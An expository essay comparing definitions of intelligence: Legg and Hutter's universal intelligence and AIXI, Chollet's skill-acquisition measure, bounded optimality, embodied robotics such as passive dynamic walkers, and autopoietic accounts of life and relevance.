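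Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing before the end of the game. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of these together and discovered new opening sequences. The same method produced different skills in chess. They accept that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

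Legg and Hutter add up results over many environments, but Silver and colleagues think one rich environment is enough, because a single life contains many different problems. They also think the choice of reward may not matter much. A squirrel would need most of the same skills whether it maximised its survival time, avoided pain or produced as many young as possible. Survival can therefore be either the reward itself or a subgoal of an agent that has to stay alive to collect some other reward.

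"Reward is enough" does not guarantee that agents will learn at a reasonable speed, and it acknowledges that environments can be constructed in which learning fails. This makes its hypothesis hard to refute, because if an ability fails to appear, a defender can say that the world was too simple or that the agent was not good enough at maximising reward.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object in their title to using a single number for reward. Gaveau and colleagues had a similar doubt about organisms. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can already represent a weighted combination of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and more or less cautious attitudes to risk, though someone still has to choose the weights.

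### Where the three faculties drop out of the formula

V(π, μ) depends on two things, a policy and an environment, and everything about a system has to go into one or the other.

The formula includes the body in the environment, μ. Silver and colleagues explicitly define the agent as only the part that makes decisions and count everything outside it, including its body, as environment. Moving an arm still affects the next observation, but the formula doesn't distinguish the arm from the table it rests on. If a squirrel's brain were moved into a body with better paws, it would be the same agent, π, in a different μ. It would collect more nuts, but its universal intelligence would stay the same.

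The agent's computation happens outside the environment μ. The environment receives only the agent's actions, so it cannot respond to how the agent worked them out. The two also take turns, so the environment does not change while the agent computes. AIXI can compare infinitely many possible futures between one observation and the next, and in that time nothing happens to it and it uses no energy or memory.

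The formula doesn't represent self-rewriting separately, because π already includes any change that an agent makes to itself in response to its history. A change that comes from outside is harder to represent. Suppose that pressing a certain button scrambles the agent's program. An environment can penalize the press by giving no reward afterward, or by no longer responding to the agent's actions. But it can't represent the scrambling itself for all agents, because what the scrambled program would do depends on the original code, and μ has to be the same rule for every agent. An environment that contained one agent's code could describe the damage to that agent, but it would be wrong about every other agent.

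The definition leaves out survival motivation because the environment supplies the reward. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification. Strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans it happens internally, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with complete control of its own reward could set it to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest a more accurate scheme would have three parts (an agent, an environment and a separate goal system), but for their purposes they treat the goal system as part of the environment. As a result, staying alive matters to an agent only if the environment μ rewards it or makes later rewards depend on it.

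In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for answering "yes" and loses it for answering "no". By the thirteenth note a sensible player has learned to say "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Their formula would represent the player's death as a reward of zero at every later step, with the agent π still choosing actions.

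Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version in which the environment can stop producing observations. They mention that one could read this as the agent's death, but they treat it as a technical device on which nothing hinges. (How AIXI would behave when facing such a death is a separate question.)

### Definitions that cannot be computed

Because K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means a program can keep improving its estimate but never finishes with the exact value.

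Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, though nobody can check for every kind. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. In practice, one could test an agent on a large sample of environments and replace K with a computable complexity measure that also counts a program's running time.

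José Hernández-Orallo had already created a test of this kind, the C-Test, in which people continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. The questions are graded by difficulty using a computable variant of K. Legg and Hutter report that people's results were intuitively reasonable, but they object that the test only measures prediction, because a person's answers don't affect what comes next.

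Leike and Hutter also prove that some computable policy scores as close to AIXI as one likes. They use a version of the measure that gives almost no weight to rewards in the distant future, so the policy can follow a stored table of what AIXI would do for a large number of steps and then do anything at all. Such a table exists, though there is no general procedure for filling it in. So although AIXI is uncomputable, no fixed gap separates its score from the scores of machines that could in principle be built.

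### Dependence on the reference machine

K depends on the programming language, so the theory specifies a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Using a different machine changes K by at most a constant, but K is an exponent in an environment's weight, so ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024. In the toy case, a language that described Change in 2 bits and Up in 3 would reverse the ranking: alternating would score 0.219 and always moving up would score 0.135.

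Legg and Hutter knew that a new reference machine could change the order of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They call the resulting starting beliefs a "dogmatic prior".

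An AIXI with these beliefs follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than some small ε from doing so. If ε is 0.01, it gives the threat a probability of about 99%, so it expects a reward of less than 0.01 from disobeying. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because while it obeys, its observations are the same whether or not the threat is real. In a task that rewards predicting zeros and ones correctly, such an AIXI could get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

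AIXI can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when it is built on one reference machine and scored on another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the task is only to predict a computable binary sequence, changing the reference machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so evidence eventually corrects bad starting beliefs. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so if a false belief keeps it from trying something, it won't learn that the belief is false.

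One reply is that a machine built to threaten agents is unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines based on how easily each simulates the others, but no such ranking exists. Another idea is to require short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the requirement might not exclude much. When ε is 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

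A different remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), part of a line of work that puts the agent inside the world it predicts, mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible environment at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Another exploring agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, approaches the best achievable reward on average over time, whatever the reference machine. But it does this by taking actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It could also meet the standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, since any action is then the best available. Exploration changes how the agent behaves, but the scores in the measure still depend on the reference machine.

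### Bounded optimality

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted a definition of intelligence that some real machine could satisfy. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, starts from the fact that any actual machine has finite speed and memory and can therefore run only a finite number of programs. One of these, or a small group of equivalent ones, will do better than all the others in the kind of environment the designer has in mind. That program is "bounded optimal" for that machine. If M is the machine and p is a program, the problem is to find the p that makes

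V(M running p, μ)

as large as possible on average over the chosen environments.

This restores part of what the standard formula leaves out, because two programs that eventually give the same answers can now get different scores if one answers too late. Silver and colleagues similarly allow for an agent's limited capacity. In their example, a lion attacks while the agent is still deciding whether to run. In an earlier paper, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Devika Subramanian argue that one can construct programs and prove that they are bounded optimal, and they do so for a particular class of designs. They also suggest that AI could be described as the study of bounded optimality, but admit that this claim may not last.

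Legg and Hutter considered including resource limits in the definition and decided against it. They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, mentioning them adds nothing. If someone discovered a far more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And people wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against dividing a score by the resources used, but Russell's proposal doesn't do that. It selects the program p that does best on a given machine M. But M stays fixed, and as described here p cannot damage it, redesign it or let its power run out.

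### Chollet's definition: efficiency at acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet accepts that intelligence shows itself in coping with many tasks but denies that success measures it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a developer can "buy" skill at any task known in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When it became available to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Skill, in Chollet's account, is what intelligence produces, and what matters is how efficiently a system acquires it. His formula, slightly simplified, is:

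I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ_C p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value that the person measuring puts on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. GD, the generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the shortest solution that is still missing after one takes into account both the system's initial state and the shortest program that does best in training. P, for priors, is the share of the solution already present in the system at the start. E, for experience, is the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution.

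Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with GD = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5, the fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 for the quicker learner and 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1 for the slower one. A system whose developer had built in the whole solution would get close to zero, because its GD would be close to zero.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. He argues that preparing for the unexpected means keeping information that the simplest explanation of the past would leave out. For example, a program might learn to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which would fail if the next point, −0.1, turned out to be true. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. The example shows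 that the shortest rule can fail, but not how often, and Legg and Hutter claim only that preferring simplicity helps on average.

Chollet also thinks that universal intelligence is the wrong goal. A very fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes, but would die on Venus or at the bottom of the sea. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding short routes between points on a flat map, but very bad at finding the longest route, and they can hardly reason about shapes in four dimensions. Any measure of intelligence therefore needs a chosen range of tasks, and for human-like AI he chooses tasks that matter to humans. This gives up the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted, although Leike and Hutter's results cast doubt on how much of it they had.

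Chollet's formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it can't be computed either. The practical version is ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to be new to whoever takes them and to require only basic knowledge, such as how to count and how objects behave. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favourable to the definition but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

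Chollet's definition captures the three faculties only slightly better. His system has a self-update function that changes its internal state after each piece of feedback, but the function itself is fixed. The system's goal is to produce skilful programs, and he says he does not try to model why it should pursue that goal. He mentions that one could also count energy and risk against a system, since exploring can be dangerous for a living thing, but he leaves them out because he thinks focusing on efficient use of information is more useful for AI research at present.

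*A Matter of Time* (2026) takes some of these resources into account. Its first approximation divides the skill a system gains by the total resources it uses, including data, energy, development and time. It then multiplies the result by a term for viability, the system's success in maintaining the conditions of its own existence. A machine that learned quickly while destroying those conditions would lose most of its score. In a more detailed version, improvement counts only while the system meets a criterion of viability. The person doing the measuring has to declare that criterion, just as Egbert had to decide when a simulated bacterium was dead.

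## The view that intelligence is the activity of a body

Defining intelligence as success across environments treats the body as part of the environment. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Rolf Pfeifer, the philosopher Andy Clark and others think this hides much of what makes behaviour intelligent. In their view, limbs, materials and surroundings do a lot of what looks like calculation, so describing only the controller (the brain or program that sends commands to the body) means describing the wrong thing.

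Chiel (2009) connects the idea with the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who held that animals do not move by neural activity alone. Pfeifer and Gomez give an example in *Interacting with the real world*. If you twist your right hand until the palm faces right and then let go, the arm turns back without the brain having to control it, because its muscles and tendons act like a damped spring.

Clark extends the argument to things outside the body. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper writes down each partial result and reads it back later. The paper serves as part of their memory, so a model of the person's brain alone would not explain how they reached the answer.

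### Brooks's layered robots

Early mobile robots typically worked in stages. A program turned camera images into a model of the room, used the model to make a plan, and then sent commands to the motors. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date. In the mid-1980s Brooks, at MIT, began building robots without a central model. He divided the control program into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced an activity of its own. One early robot had three:

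1. Avoid: move away from anything close, and stop if something is directly ahead.
2. Wander: choose a new random direction every few seconds.
3. Explore: pick a distant place and head for it.

All three layers run at once. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer keeps working if the higher one fails. Suppose the robot is heading down a corridor when a person steps in front of it. The first layer turns it aside, and the third steers it back on course once the way is clear. The robot's program represents neither the person nor a route around them, although an observer might think the robot had planned such a route. Pfeifer and Gomez conclude from cases like this that complex behaviour doesn't imply a complex mechanism.

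Brooks liked to say that the world is its own best model. Herbert, a later robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans from desks. Its arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the rest of the program that the robot had reached a can. Its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers.

Many critics thought Brooks rejected every kind of internal representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that borrows the title of his best-known paper, quotes his reply that he rejected traditional models and explicit goals but allowed partial models of the world. Another critic argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that AI researchers could study complete agents just as well in software environments such as operating systems.

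### Walking without a computer

McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, describes a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope with no motor and no controller. He explains the physics by starting with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on the ends of its spokes. The wheel loses speed each time a spoke hits the ground, and gains speed as it moves downhill. Let E be its energy of motion just after an impact, G the energy it gains from the slope in each step, and η the fraction of its speed that survives the next impact. Since energy depends on the square of speed,

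E_next = η²(E + G)

Suppose η² is 0.64 and G is 9. A wheel with an energy of 16 has 0.64 × (16 + 9) = 16 after the next impact, so it keeps that speed. A wheel that starts at 25 drops to 21.8, then 19.7, and approaches 16. One that starts at 10 rises to 12.2, then 13.5, and also approaches 16, provided it is moving fast enough to tip over each spoke. The wheel settles at a steady speed although nothing measures or corrects its speed.

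McGeer's walker has stiff legs with curved feet and a hinge at the hip. One leg rolls forward over its foot while the other swings through like a pendulum. When the swinging foot lands, the legs swap roles. On a slope of 2.5%, the machine walked at 0.46 metres a second. It had a central leg with an outer leg on each side, so it could not fall sideways.

In *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) describe a robot that did not need the extra leg. It weighed 4.8 kilograms and walked down a 3.1-degree slope at 0.51 metres a second, using 1.3 watts from gravity. According to Pfeifer and Gomez, it depended on details such as soft heels, swinging arms and wide feet that guided its sideways motion.

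Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*, describe three robots from Cornell, Delft and MIT that use small motors or artificial muscles to walk on level ground. The Cornell robot's control program has 68 lines. When a switch detects that the left foot is about to land, the program releases a spring that makes the right ankle push off. A small motor then pulls the right foot back and reloads the spring, the right knee unlocks, and the leg swings forward. The program doesn't control the robot's speed, path or joint movements, which follow from its mechanical design and the push at the ankle.

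The cost of transport is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance, and it can be used to compare walkers of different sizes. The Cornell robot uses 11 watts, weighs about 125 newtons and walks at 0.4 metres a second, so its cost of transport is 11/(125 × 0.4), or about 0.2. The table compares it with the other robots, a person, and Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot that controlled the angle of every joint throughout each step. The mechanical cost of transport includes only the work that muscles or motors do on the body.

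| Walker | Total cost | Mechanical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least 0.02 (estimate) |
| Asimo (estimates) | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Per unit of weight and distance, the Cornell robot used about a sixteenth as much total energy as Asimo. The Delft and MIT robots did far less mechanical work than Asimo but used more total energy. The Delft robot lost most of its energy in reducing the pressure of its compressed gas, and the MIT robot carried a powerful computer on a light, slow body. A well-designed body can therefore save mechanical work without making the whole machine efficient.

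The Cornell robot could only walk forward, and at its best succeeded in about 30% of attempts. Bhounsule (2017), in *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, concludes that robots of this kind are efficient but have shown limited stability, robustness and versatility.

The MIT robot shows that the body can also make learning easier. With its motors at their zero position, it behaved like an unpowered walker, so learning started from something close to walking. A program made small random changes to 35 numbers in the controller and used their effects to improve the gait. The robot typically learned to walk in ten minutes, or about 600 steps. Collins and colleagues report that earlier learning robots had needed either a prohibitive number of simulated trials or ready-made movements.

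### Pfeifer's design principles

Pfeifer wanted to turn results like these into a theory of intelligence. With Gomez he lists eight principles for designing an agent:

| Principle | What it asks of a designer |
|---|---|
| Three constituents | Consider the surroundings, the task and the agent together |
| Complete agent | Study agents that have bodies, act on their own and supply their own needs |
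| Parallel processes | Run many processes at once, linked largely through the world |
| Sensory-motor coordination | Let movements produce useful sensations |
| Cheap design | Exploit physics and the surroundings |
| Redundancy | Use overlapping senses that rely on different physics, such as sight and touch |
| Ecological balance | Match senses, motors and nervous system, and share the work between shape, materials and control |
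| Value | Include something that drives the agent and marks results as good or bad |

Five more are about method. For example, researchers should build things to understand them, and should explain behaviour on the timescales of the present moment, a lifetime and evolution.

Two robots illustrate cheap design and ecological balance. Puppy has four legs that only swing back and forth. Springs, a flexible spine and the position of the battery turn this swinging into a running gait in which all four feet sometimes leave the ground. The gait stabilises itself, but only if the feet have little friction with the floor. Stumpy has just two powered joints, but its springy feet and weighted upper beam let it move forward or sideways and turn on the spot.

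Sensory-motor coordination connects movement with perception. When a person picks up a cup, the fingertips receive rich sensations, and the anatomy of the arm brings the cup into view almost automatically. What the person sees then changes along with what they feel. Pfeifer and Gomez think this makes it much easier to learn to tell objects apart.

The principles help designers, but they are not yet a formal description. Two engineers could follow "cheap design" and still disagree about which robot fits it better. Pfeifer and Gomez call their paper conceptual rather than technical. Other researchers have since proposed numerical measures of how much a body contributes.

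### Dreyfus and the frame problem

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to a similar view by criticising programs that apply rules to stored facts about the world. His argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) overlaps with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a program stores 100 facts about a kitchen and has 20 possible actions. Logic alone doesn't imply that opening the fridge leaves the walls the same colour, so without some shortcut, a programmer might have to write up to 2,000 statements about which actions leave which facts unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless something changes them.

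Dreyfus addressed the harder question of which facts matter. The paint on a wall is normally irrelevant to someone opening a fridge, but it matters if it is wet and the door will touch it. A programmer could add a rule for wet paint, but the rule would have exceptions, and the program would need more rules to recognise them, a regress that Dreyfus thought had no end.

In his view, people avoid it because they never start from a neutral list of facts. Someone who comes into the kitchen hungry sees the fridge as a place to find food and doesn't consider the walls. Their needs, habits and position in the room have already narrowed what matters.

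Brooks's robots don't settle the question. Dreyfus later objected that they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings, so their designers have already decided what is relevant. Dreyfus's argument also works best against hand-written facts and rules. Language models learn from text which details usually matter, and they often pick out the right ones without a body. They may do this differently from people, but it is at least an alternative to writing the rules by hand.

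### Why a formal description might be difficult

The difficulty begins with the connection between controller and body. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models an agent and its environment as coupled dynamical systems, each affecting how the other changes. Behaviour generally comes from both systems together.

Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) studies one example in detail, a simulated agent that moves left and right as objects fall towards it and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. A process modelled on evolution set the properties of its 14 artificial neurons. The best agent centres each object in its field of view and then scans back and forth across it. It narrows its scans if the object is a circle and moves away if it is a diamond. It scored 97% on average in 10,000 random trials.

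Beer's model has 16 equations, but a simplified version with two is enough to show the problem. Let s be the activity of the controller, and x the distance from the agent to the object, measured to the right:

Controller: τ ds/dt = −s + kx

Body: dx/dt = −cs

Here τ measures how slowly the controller responds, k is the strength of the signal from the eye, and c is how fast the body moves for a given command. The second equation has a minus sign because moving right brings an object on the right closer.

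Nobody can solve the first equation for s without knowing x at every moment, and x depends on how the body moves. Nor can anyone solve the second for x without knowing s. An experimenter who held x fixed would see s settle at kx, with no sign of scanning. Combining the equations gives

τ d²s/dt² + ds/dt + kcs = 0

The solutions swing back and forth, by less each time, if 4τkc is greater than 1. If τ and k are both 1, a body with c = 1 overshoots the object and swings back, but one with c = 0.2 approaches it without overshooting. The controller is the same in both cases, so knowing the controller alone is not enough to predict which will happen.

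Real agents combine many such loops. Jaeger warns in *Modulated Modules* that a behaviour designed on its own is likely to change qualitatively once it interacts with other behaviours and with sensor input, and offers a mathematical technique that partly protects against this. Beer adds in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* that these systems are often in transition, change on several timescales at once and are subject to varying outside influences.

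The relevant physics is also continuous and differs from one body to another. Pfeifer and Gomez contrast the real world with chess, where every position is exactly defined and the rules fix the available moves. The Cornell team tried feet with different curves and stiffnesses, and only one design walked. They could not have identified that design from a general description of two-legged walking.

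Simulations can leave out the details that decide such cases. McGeer measured his walker carefully and calculated how it should move, but the real machine stepped more slowly. He suspected friction at its rubber soles, so he added a small friction term to the equations, equivalent to the weight of 25 grams pulling at the hip. This brought the calculation much closer to the observations, though he couldn't measure the friction separately. With friction included, the equations predicted that walking would be unstable on slopes below 0.8%. A small discrepancy remained, which he attributed to imprecise modeling of the foot hitting the ground.

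The MIT team avoided the gap between simulation and reality by training the powered robot entirely on physical hardware. Engineers now often train walking robots in simulation while randomly varying friction, mass and motor strength, so that the controller works across a range of conditions that they hope includes the real ones. This narrows the gap without requiring an exact model of the body, but engineers still have to choose what to vary.

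### The objection from physics and engineering

In his foreword to Pfeifer and Bongard's *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Brooks questions the habit of describing the brain as a computer. He points out that one could also describe gravity as sending information from one body to another, but that this would not help much in calculating a planet's orbit. But physicists do calculate orbits, using coupled equations, and engineers likewise model aircraft together with their autopilots. When two systems affect each other, the usual method is to solve their equations together, as with s and x above.

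Researchers on embodiment also describe coupled systems mathematically. McGeer says that the walking cycle and its stability are "easily calculated". *The dynamics of perception and action* models people and their surroundings as coupled systems in tasks such as bouncing a ball on a racquet and braking a vehicle. Weinstein (2022) treats environment, body and brain as inseparable parts of one mathematical system. So coupling alone doesn't make embodied feedback impossible to describe formally.

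Defenders of the view can reply that each of these models covers one body and one task, and that someone has already chosen which variables to include. In Beer's simulation, objects fall at constant speed and the agent's velocity follows directly from its motor signals, so its body has no inertia or friction. Someone modelling a hand that can pick up any cup in any kitchen would not know in advance which properties of skin, cup and table to include. The modeller now faces Dreyfus's problem of relevance.

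The reply is a good reason to expect slow progress, because models of particular bodies may not add up to a general theory. It doesn't show that any particular body is impossible to describe, and a modeller can add a missing detail after finding it, as McGeer did with friction. But even a complete set of equations would leave open how to define intelligence. A planet and its star are also coupled, and nobody calls them intelligent, so a definition based on embodied feedback has to specify what else the loop needs. Some researchers look for the answer in the way living things maintain themselves.

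## The view that intelligence is what living things do to stay alive

Some philosophers and biologists think a feedback loop can be intelligent only if it belongs to a system whose survival depends on how it interacts with its surroundings. A bacterium meets this condition because it falls apart unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself, whereas a planet stays in orbit without doing any work.

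The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version of the idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as systems that produce themselves. Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo built on this in the enactive approach, which holds that an organism gives its surroundings their meaning by acting in them. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, in their organisational approach, concentrate on how an organism's parts maintain one another. These writers don't all hold the same theory. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) say that later enactive work extends the original account of self-production and perhaps departs from it.

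All of them expect more of a body than Brooks or Pfeifer did. Bruiger (2021), in *What is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, complains that much research on embodied robots focuses on how a body's shape can replace internal representations and overlooks how a living body depends on its environment. McGeer's walking machine walks mostly because of how its body is built, but stopping halfway down the slope has no consequences for it.

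Bruiger defines intelligence in biological terms as the ability to survive. Legg and Hutter had objected that such a standard might make bacteria the most intelligent life on earth. Bruiger accepts that every living species is smart enough for its own niche, and suggests that general intelligence evolves only in unstable conditions because it requires a lot of brain tissue, which takes many resources to maintain. The definition can therefore identify which things are intelligent, but ranking them would require another measure.

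### Autopoiesis, precariousness and adaptivity

Autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", is the process by which a system continually produces its own components and boundary. The Vienna biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a single cell such as *E. coli* does this. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes and the fats assemble into membranes, but only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Proteins in the membrane maintain that composition by controlling what enters and leaves the cell, and the metabolism produces those proteins too.

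Moreno and Mossio describe the loop in more general terms. In their sense, a constraint is something that steers a process without being changed by it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a chemical reaction. A set of constraints has organisational closure if each one depends on at least one other in the set and helps to produce at least one other. A car engine contains constraints, such as the cylinders that direct the expanding gas, but it has no closure because it doesn't make cylinders.

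A system is precarious if it decays unless it acts. A rock can last for millions of years without doing anything, but the proteins in *E. coli* keep breaking down, and if the cell runs out of fuel it can't replace them. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". The cell doesn't depend on any particular piece of matter, but it has to keep replacing its parts.

In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) separate precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate all three with a glider from the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five lit squares that travels diagonally across the grid and can break up if it hits something. Anyone describing precariousness formally therefore has to specify which kind of fragility they mean.

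A cell with enough fuel for an hour and a cell with enough for a minute are both autopoietic, because both are still producing themselves. Under that definition, the second cell is no worse off than the first until it dies, so Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, adds adaptivity as a further condition. An adaptive system registers when it is close to the limits of its viability, distinguishes changes that bring it closer from changes that take it further away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second.

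Egbert and colleagues' simulated cell, whose metabolism affects how it swims, comes close to this. A cell that responded only to sugar at its receptors would swim the same way whether starving or well fed. Barandiaran has expressed such needs mathematically, for example as the rate at which an organism must replace its sugar to stay viable.

Thompson uses sucrose to explain how this gives an organism's surroundings meaning. Sucrose is food only in relation to a bacterium whose metabolism can use it, since nothing in the molecule's structure alone makes it food.

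### From mattering to intelligence

The case for basing intelligence on life runs roughly as follows:

1. Things matter only to a system that can cease to exist and has to act to prevent it.
2. What matters to a system fixes what counts as a problem for it. A lack of sugar is a problem for *E. coli* but not for a pebble in the same water.
3. Solving problems presupposes that something counts as a problem.
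4. Intelligence involves solving problems, so it rests on self-maintenance.

The third step is hard to deny, but it doesn't specify who must have the problem. Deep Blue solved chess problems that mattered to its programmers but not to it. Bruiger answers that a tool shows only the intelligence of whoever designed or uses it.

Bruiger also considers the comparison with flight, which engineers achieved without copying flapping wings. Bruiger argues that birds and aeroplanes share more than aerodynamics, because both serve a living creature's wish to get somewhere. But an aeroplane on autopilot still flies while its pilot sleeps. A machine could likewise be intelligent while serving someone else's needs. If so, the argument shows only that someone must have needs, and that need not be the machine.

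Jaeger avoids this difficulty by including goals in the definition. In his account, general intelligence requires reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks that only the first three can be properly formalized, and that AI research deals only with those. A system whose goals all come from outside would then lack general intelligence, however well it performed. Legg and Hutter's definition allows any goal from any source, so someone who starts from it has no reason to accept this requirement.

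The first step is more doubtful. A person who could not die might still mind being in pain. Animals also do things that shorten their lives. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards. Jaeger explains most such sacrifices by the benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. This is reasonable, but it means that more matters to a salmon than its own survival.

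A defender of this view could still argue that motives first arose in beings that had to keep themselves alive, even if some motives now work against survival. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether motives could also arise in some other way.

### How one process could contain all three faculties

If the argument is right, embodied feedback, self-rewriting and survival motivation are three descriptions of one process. *E. coli* uses energy and materials from its food to build flagella, which it turns to reach more food. The same activity moves the cell, rebuilds it and keeps it alive.

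Jaeger compares this with a computer, where the cell's DNA could be seen as the program and the enzymes that read it as the processor. An ordinary program doesn't build the processor that runs it, but the cell makes these enzymes by reading the DNA. The enzymes also work only after folding in the right fluid, which the DNA sequence doesn't specify.

Legg and Hutter's formula splits this process up, putting the body and the source of reward in the environment μ and any change of rule in the policy π. If embodied feedback, self-rewriting and the drive to survive are one process, adding them back one at a time would not restore the connection between them, and neither would listing them with a separate score for each.

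A machine can have some of the three without the others. The Cornell robot's body shapes its movements, but the robot can't repair itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agents' code, but people maintain the computers it runs on. Jaeger accepts that a simulation can imitate self-production by using a program that redefines its own rules as it runs, but says that no current AI method works this way.

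Even in a cell, rebuilding a part does not always mean rewriting a rule, since a cell can replace a worn enzyme with an identical copy. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that the connections between an organism's components must keep changing for it to go on producing itself. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose but has lactose, for example, it starts to make large amounts of enzymes that it had hardly made before. One could describe this as a new rule or, using the standard agent and environment framework, as one fixed rule that covers both sugars.

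### The problem of relevance

Dreyfus argued that people avoid an endless regress of rules because their needs and habits have already narrowed down what matters. Jaeger and colleagues extend this to all organisms, using the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, someone has already fixed the variables, the possible actions and the goal. A program that plans delivery routes, for example, has a list of addresses, the distances between them and a total to minimise. In a large world, nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. For a fox crossing a field, that could include the wind, a rustle in the grass or an open gate.

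Two pioneers of AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, defined a problem by a starting state, a goal state and the actions available for moving between them. Once a problem is in this form, a program can search for a solution. Jaeger and colleagues ask how a problem gets into this form. A program could try different sets of variables and keep the set that worked best, but it would need a list of sets to try and a measure of "best". Choosing those is another problem of the same kind, which raises the same question again, without end.

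Simon had also studied rules of thumb, which save time by ignoring most of the available information. They don't stop the regress, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can tell which rule applies.

Relevant things also share no property that a program could look for, because what is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Water is like syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled organism much smaller than a grain of rice, so it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the stickiness but has to deal with the flow of water around its body, which is why it has flippers and a fish-like shape.

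Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism can begin to work out what is relevant because it has goals of its own, and a feature of its surroundings is relevant if it helps or hinders those goals. The organism also balances opposing strategies, such as exploring new ground and exploiting what it has found, and changes the balance as it sees how well each is working. They also claim that no algorithm could capture this process completely. That claim is about computability, as is Robert Rosen's theorem about living systems, and it needs a separate argument.

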